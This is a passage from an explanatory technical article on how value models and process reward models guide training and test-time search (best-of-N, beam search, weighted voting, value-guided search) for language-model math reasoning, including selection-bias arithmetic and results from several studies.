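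A critic's predictions can also save computation by helping to select training problems. S3AC combines the critic's predicted success rate with the policy's record on each problem and favours problems with a success rate near 50%. With one solution per problem, this raised the 35-billion-parameter model's best average from 74.4% to 76.9% in a test with smaller batches. With a group of solutions per problem, it wasted fewer solutions on problems that the policy always or never solved.

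With several solutions per problem, the improved critics consistently lead, but none of these studies gives GRPO the same amount of computation. Venkatraman and colleagues used two extra eight-GPU machines for every run with a critic. Shen and colleagues' critic also slowed each update. In the time S3AC took to make 1,520 updates on the 35-billion-parameter model, their version of GRPO could have made about 1,930 to 2,130, but they stopped it at 1,600.

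## Choosing among partial solutions by their scores

Developers also use value models after training, to decide which attempts at a new problem to continue and which answer to return. The program has no answer key for a new problem, so it can't correct a wrong score, and choosing the attempt or answer with the highest score tends to select one whose score is too high.

### Best-of-N, beam search and tree search

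*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) describes best-of-N and beam search as the two basic ways to use step scores. Best-of-N chooses among complete solutions, while beam search chooses among partial ones.

The usual alternative to best-of-N is majority voting, which needs no value model. Weighted voting combines the two by adding the scores of all solutions that give the same answer. Suppose the policy writes five solutions to the counting problem. Two give the correct answer, 67, and score 0.7 and 0.6. Three give 83 and score 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. Best-of-N returns 83 because the solution scoring 0.8 gives that answer, and majority voting returns 83 by three votes to two. Weighted voting returns 67, with a total of 1.3 against 1.1.

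At each step of a beam search, the policy generates e continuations of each of b prefixes, the value model scores the b × e new prefixes, and the program keeps the best b. The search generates about as much text as b × e complete solutions but produces only b answers. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* tested beam search with a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, keeping four prefixes and trying four to twelve continuations of each. A value model trained only on final outcomes remained competitive. The paper's method, which is also trained on step labels, scored 4.9 points higher at the widest setting with a 4-billion-parameter scorer.

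Tree search can also return to a prefix that it set aside earlier. The x1 system retrains its value model on the trees it builds, but the same kind of search can run with a fixed one. Without an answer key, the search has no true rewards to use, so further visits only add more of the model's own predictions to the average.

### Combining the scores of several steps

A scored solution has one score per step, but best-of-N needs a single score for the whole solution. The right way to combine the step scores depends on what they mean.

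If each score is the probability that a step is correct, given that the earlier steps are, the product of the scores is the probability that every step is correct. Three steps with scores of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.81. The minimum, 0.9, is cruder because it reflects only the weakest step, but it doesn't fall just because a solution is long.

A value already accounts for the whole prefix and the risk of later mistakes. Suppose a solution has ten easy steps followed by a difficult one that the policy gets right 90% of the time. The value is 0.9 after each of the ten easy steps. Multiplying these ten values gives 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, because it counts the same 10% risk of failure ten times.

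The table compares two finished solutions to the counting problem. The first starts with a2 (adding 50 and 33 to get 83), corrects the mistake and ends with 67. The second starts with a1 (subtracting the 16 multiples of 6) but miscalculates and ends with 57.

| Answer | Values after each step | Product | Minimum | Average | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 0.20, 0.35, 0.80, 0.90, 0.97, 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 1 |
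| 57 | 0.90, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.30 |

Choosing by the product or the minimum gives the wrong answer because the first solution's score stays low even after its mistake is corrected. Using the last value gives the correct answer.

Zhang and colleagues confirmed this pattern with best-of-8 selection. The last score worked much better than the product or the minimum for several models trained on rollout labels, but worse than either for models trained on human labels or on a larger model's judgments. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) likewise found that the last score did poorly for models trained on human step labels and much better for models trained on outcomes. A correct last step is weak evidence that the answer is right, because the step can follow correctly from an earlier error.

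The difference between the methods can be small in practice. Zhang and colleagues found that in four open models, including Math-Shepherd's, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions, so the minimum and the last score are the same for those solutions.

### Why the winning score is too high

Choosing the highest-scoring candidate favours those whose scores are too high, just as the maximum in Q-learning favours steps that the network overrates. This selection error grows with the number of candidates. In the table, as in the earlier example of 20 candidate steps, every candidate has a true value of 0.5, and the scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. With eight candidates, the highest score averages 0.64, but the chosen candidate's true value is still 0.5.

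| Candidates | Average winning score | True value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

For large pools of n candidates, the excess is roughly σ√(2 ln n), where σ is the standard deviation of the errors.

Choosing does help when the candidates' true values differ. If those values also have a standard deviation of 0.1 around 0.5, the highest-scoring of eight candidates has an average score of 0.70 and an average true value of 0.60, so half of the apparent gain over 0.5 is real.

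Over several rounds, the winner's score rises further above its true value if the errors persist. If the model makes an independent error at every prefix, the winner scores about 0.64 in each round. But the cause of an error often stays in the text, such as a confident tone that the model scores too highly. If each new step adds its own lasting error, three rounds of choosing among eight raise the score to about 0.93 while the true value is still 0.5.

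Repeated selection can also permanently discard good prefixes. If only one prefix in the beam can lead to the right answer, and each round has a 90% chance of keeping it, the chance that it is still in the beam after ten rounds is 35%.

Averaging several scores for each partial solution reduces the problem when the errors are independent. With four scores averaged, the standard deviation falls to 0.05 and the winner among eight partial solutions scores 0.57. Averaging scores from four copies of a model would not help if they all overrate the same confident tone.

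Rollouts give an unbiased estimate of the winner's value if the program samples them after choosing the winner. If the program uses them to make the choice, they overestimate the winner's value on average. For example, with 16 rollouts for each of eight candidates whose true success rate is 50%, the standard error of each estimate is 0.125, and the candidate with the highest estimate succeeds in 68% of its rollouts on average.

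Voting limits the effect of any one inaccurate score, though it doesn't make the scores themselves more accurate. In the counting problem, the overrated solution with a score of 0.8 won under best-of-N but lost when the scores were added up. *SCAN* (2025) compared weighted voting with choosing a single solution, scoring each solution by either its lowest or its last step score, and found that voting gave better results.

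### When more search lowers accuracy

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, derive a limit on how many candidates are worth comparing. They assume that one candidate is correct, that its true quality exceeds that of the others by Δ, and that every score has the same random error σ. The limit is

n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

Beyond a certain number of candidates, the best wrong candidate is expected to outscore the correct one, but search can still do better than a random pick. The paper's conclusion that search will degrade performance therefore doesn't follow from its assumptions. With Δ = σ, for example, the limit is between two and three candidates, yet in a pool of 16 the correct candidate still wins about a quarter of the time, compared with one time in 16 for a random pick.

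Search does worse than a random pick only if the scoring errors favour bad candidates. Suppose one candidate has a true value of 0.5, which the model scores exactly, and seven others each have a true value of 0.4, which it scores with a standard error of 0.2. The better candidate gets the highest score only 8% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random draw. This could happen if wrong solutions are also least like the model's training data.

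Dalal and colleagues tested beam search on nearly 6,000 questions in ten subjects. With a beam width of k, the search generated k continuations for each of k prefixes. The two scorers were perplexity, which measures how predictable the text is to the model that wrote it, and Math-Shepherd's process reward model.

| Policy | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Reward model, width 1 | Reward model, width 4 |
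|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

Choosing by perplexity gave lower accuracy than taking a single sample. Equal random errors would not cause this, so the losses suggest a systematic preference for predictable but wrong text. Dalal and colleagues propose subtracting the expected excess from the winning score. If every candidate has the same error, this does not change the ranking, but it would help a program decide whether the winner is good enough to accept.

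*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) finds that beam search, even with a trained value model, loses its advantage over repeated sampling as the number of solutions grows. Repeated sampling writes complete solutions without any guidance. On MATH, beam search had higher coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution) when each method produced one solution, but repeated sampling overtook it at four solutions and led by about 20 percentage points at 32.

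Beam search also considered eight candidates at each step for every solution it finished, so it used far more computation. But coverage favours repeated sampling, because a user without an answer key still has to pick one of the 32 solutions. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that voting and reward-model selection stopped improving at around 100 samples, while coverage continued to rise above 95%.

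Yu and colleagues traced 77% to 89% of the value-guided failures to selection. In these cases, the policy had written at least one valid prefix at some step, but the search kept none of the valid ones. They counted a prefix as valid if any of its rollouts succeeded, using 4 rollouts on GSM8K and 16 on MATH. Some of these prefixes probably had a low chance of success, so an accurate value model might have dropped them too.

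### Value-Guided Search

Long reasoning chains contain hundreds of paragraph breaks, so labelling and searching them step by step takes a lot of work. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* instead uses a token-level value model and chooses among partial solutions only once every few thousand tokens.

To train the model, the researchers collected solutions to about 45,000 mathematics problems from four DeepSeek reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They cut each solution at four random points and had the 1.5-billion-parameter model write one rollout from each cut. After they removed problems with no successful rollouts, 2.5 million examples remained.

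The value model, which also has 1.5 billion parameters, reads every token of a rollout and predicts whether it will end correctly, end incorrectly or reach the length limit. The score is the predicted probability that it will end correctly. A prefix that is likely to reach the limit therefore scores low, even without discounting (γ = 1).

The search works in blocks of 4,096 tokens. With a budget of N, it keeps N/2 partial solutions, has the policy write two continuations of each, and keeps the better of the two. The paper's prose describes ranking all the new blocks together, but its pseudocode chooses within each pair. Larger budgets are split among several independent searches. A weighted vote among the finished solutions then decides the answer.

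The table shows average accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and HMMT competitions. The same value model guided all three policies.

| Policy | Budget | One solution | Majority voting | Value-guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 256 | 19.4% | 39.7% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 128 | 38.2% | 50.5% | 56.4% |
| DeepSeek 14B | 64 | 49.8% | 59.6% | 61.0% |

(The abstract gives a budget of 64 for the 45.7%, but the results table gives 256.)

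For the smallest policy, weighted voting over 256 unguided solutions reached 43.2%. More than half of the six-point gain over majority voting came from the weighted final vote, and the search added 2.5 points. Choosing blocks at random with the same final vote did worse than choosing them by value, so the block scores contributed. But search brought no comparable benefit when the final answer was chosen by best-of-N instead of a vote, as one would expect if a few finished solutions had inflated scores.

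The researchers also tried block sizes from 16 to 16,384 tokens, and 4,096 was best at every budget they tested. Smaller blocks require more selections, and the prefixes in each selection differ less, so errors in the scores determine more of the outcomes.

Scoring takes well under 1% of the computation, because the program uses the value model only at the end of each block. Guided solutions were also 12% shorter, averaging 11,219 tokens instead of 12,793. Value-guided search therefore matched the accuracy of majority voting with substantially less computation.

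The gain shrank to 1.4 points for the 14-billion-parameter policy, and on AIME 2025 that policy did worse with search (59.6%) than with majority voting (67.0%). The researchers suggest that the larger policy's reasoning differs too much from the value model's training data. The scores also predict the success of the 1.5-billion-parameter model instead of that of the policy the search guides. The smaller budget may have contributed too.

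### Using search to train the policy

*Improving Math Reasoning through Value-guided Informative Search* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same value model during training. Its method, APIVIS, generates six solutions to each problem, three directly and three with search. GRPO then compares the rewards of all six, so if search finds a correct solution where the others fail, the policy learns from it.

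A step in this search is a chunk of text that normally ends at a blank line. At up to ten points in a solution, the policy proposes four chunks and the program explores them with a budget of eight simulations. The program gives each chunk a random number from a Gumbel distribution to keep the choice partly random. After each phase, it drops the lower-scoring half and looks further ahead from the rest. It then adds the best remaining chunk and that chunk's best continuation to the solution.

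When all six solutions succeed or all six fail, GRPO produces no update. Liu and colleagues therefore add a second loss that trains the policy to imitate chunks found by search that seem to improve the value. The improvement only has to exceed 0.001, and the solution doesn't have to be correct. Selection error alone could exceed that threshold. If four candidates are equally good and their value estimates have errors of 0.1, the highest estimate will be too high by about 0.10.

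The paper's theorem gives conditions under which search can't make the policy worse. If the program knows the true Q-values and favours candidates with higher ones, the expected reward is at least as high as without search. If every estimate is within ε of the true value, each choice loses at most 2ε, because the model may overrate the chosen candidate and underrate the others. Over K choices, the guarantee is

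value with search ≥ value without search − 2Kε

With K = 10 and ε = 0.05, the theorem permits a loss of 1, which is the whole range of the reward, so it guarantees nothing. The value model also stays fixed while the policy changes, so ε includes any error from predicting the success of the wrong policy. Liu and colleagues add that their search only approximates the rule in the theorem.

The next table gives average accuracy on MATH-500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and OlympiadBench. The trained policies answered without search. LATR is an earlier method that branches solutions to make them more varied.

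| Policy | Before training | GRPO | LATR | APIVIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 18.2% | 25.3% | 22.6% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.0% | 36.8% | 36.5% | 40.0% |

APIVIS did best on every test at both policy sizes, but each result comes from a single training run. Training the larger policy took 161 GPU-hours, compared with 51 for GRPO for the same number of updates. A version that searched only where the policy and the value model were uncertain took 98 GPU-hours and scored almost the same. Most of the improvement came from the search, since removing the imitation loss lowered the average by only 0.7 points.

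Over the larger policy's whole training run, 35.1% of solutions found by search were correct, compared with 29.7% of those generated directly. At the end of training, Liu and colleagues tested how well the value model ranked opening chunks of solutions to 35 held-out problems. For the larger policy, choosing the top-scored chunk gave no measurable gain. The value model may have become outdated as the policy improved, or it may be more accurate later in a solution.

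### What a discount does to the search

A discounted score makes a beam search drop accurate but slow branches, as with the two candidates whose order changed at γ ≈ 0.971. Once the search has dropped a branch, it can't benefit from that branch's higher accuracy.

Discounting also makes scores far from the end easier to confuse. Suppose two prefixes succeed 90% and 20% of the time, each after 20 more steps. Without discounting, their values differ by 0.7, and errors of 0.1 would almost never reverse their order. At γ = 0.9 the difference is 0.085, and with errors of the same size, the program picks the worse prefix about 27% of the time.

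A tree search that compares prefixes at different depths also tends to favor deeper ones, because the discount applies only to the steps that remain. At γ = 0.95, a prefix that is certain to succeed after a delay of ten steps scores 0.60. A deeper prefix with a 65% chance of succeeding on its next step scores 0.65. A program that always extends the highest-scoring prefix would choose the second, even if both solutions would have the same total length. Multiplying each score by γ once for every step already taken corrects this.

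### Models that already backtrack

Search helps less when a model can correct its own mistakes. In the counting problem, the gap between the Q-values of a1 and a2 shrank from 0.7 to 0.1 for the policy that usually repaired a2. If each score had an independent error of 0.1, a search program would pick the better step almost every time with the larger gap but only about 76% of the time with the smaller one, where a wrong choice would also matter less.

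*Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) found that external process reward models gave QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 little or no benefit, and sometimes did worse than majority voting. This may be partly because reward models trained on short solutions don't suit long ones. In the Value-Guided Search experiments, a 7-billion-parameter reward model from Zhang and colleagues raised the small DeepSeek policy only from 39.7% to 40.2%, while the value model trained on long chains raised it to 45.7%. The DeepSeek policies there all backtrack, so search can still help models that do. Some of the gain probably came from avoiding unproductive loops, since up to half of the smallest model's unguided responses never finished.

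In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) found that widening a beam search guided by the model's own probabilities left accuracy unchanged or lowered it for reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B. This matches the perplexity results from Dalal and colleagues, but it is not evidence against search guided by a trained value model.

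STEP, the program in *Hidden States as Early Signals* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), starts 64 solutions, never branches them, and stops the lowest-scoring one whenever the GPU runs out of memory. The scorer is a two-layer network that reads the policy's hidden states at paragraph breaks. It was trained on 10,000 solutions, with each step labeled by the solution's final outcome. STEP averages a solution's scores so far to reduce noise, but the average changes slowly when the policy corrects a mistake.

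The results separate the effect of weighted voting from that of stopping solutions early.

| Policy and test | Majority voting | Weighted vote, all 64 solutions | Weighted vote, with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 86.7% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, HMMT 2025 | 65.0% | 71.7% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 83.3% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, HMMT 2025 | 70.0% | 75.8% | 73.3% |

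Using the scores in the vote improved accuracy. Stopping solutions early reduced that gain by up to 2.5 points, but made STEP 45% to 70% faster than majority voting on average. With the DeepSeek model on HMMT 2025, most of the time saved came from solutions no longer waiting for memory. Waiting time fell from 1,526 seconds to zero, while text generation time fell from 1,256 to 1,024 seconds.
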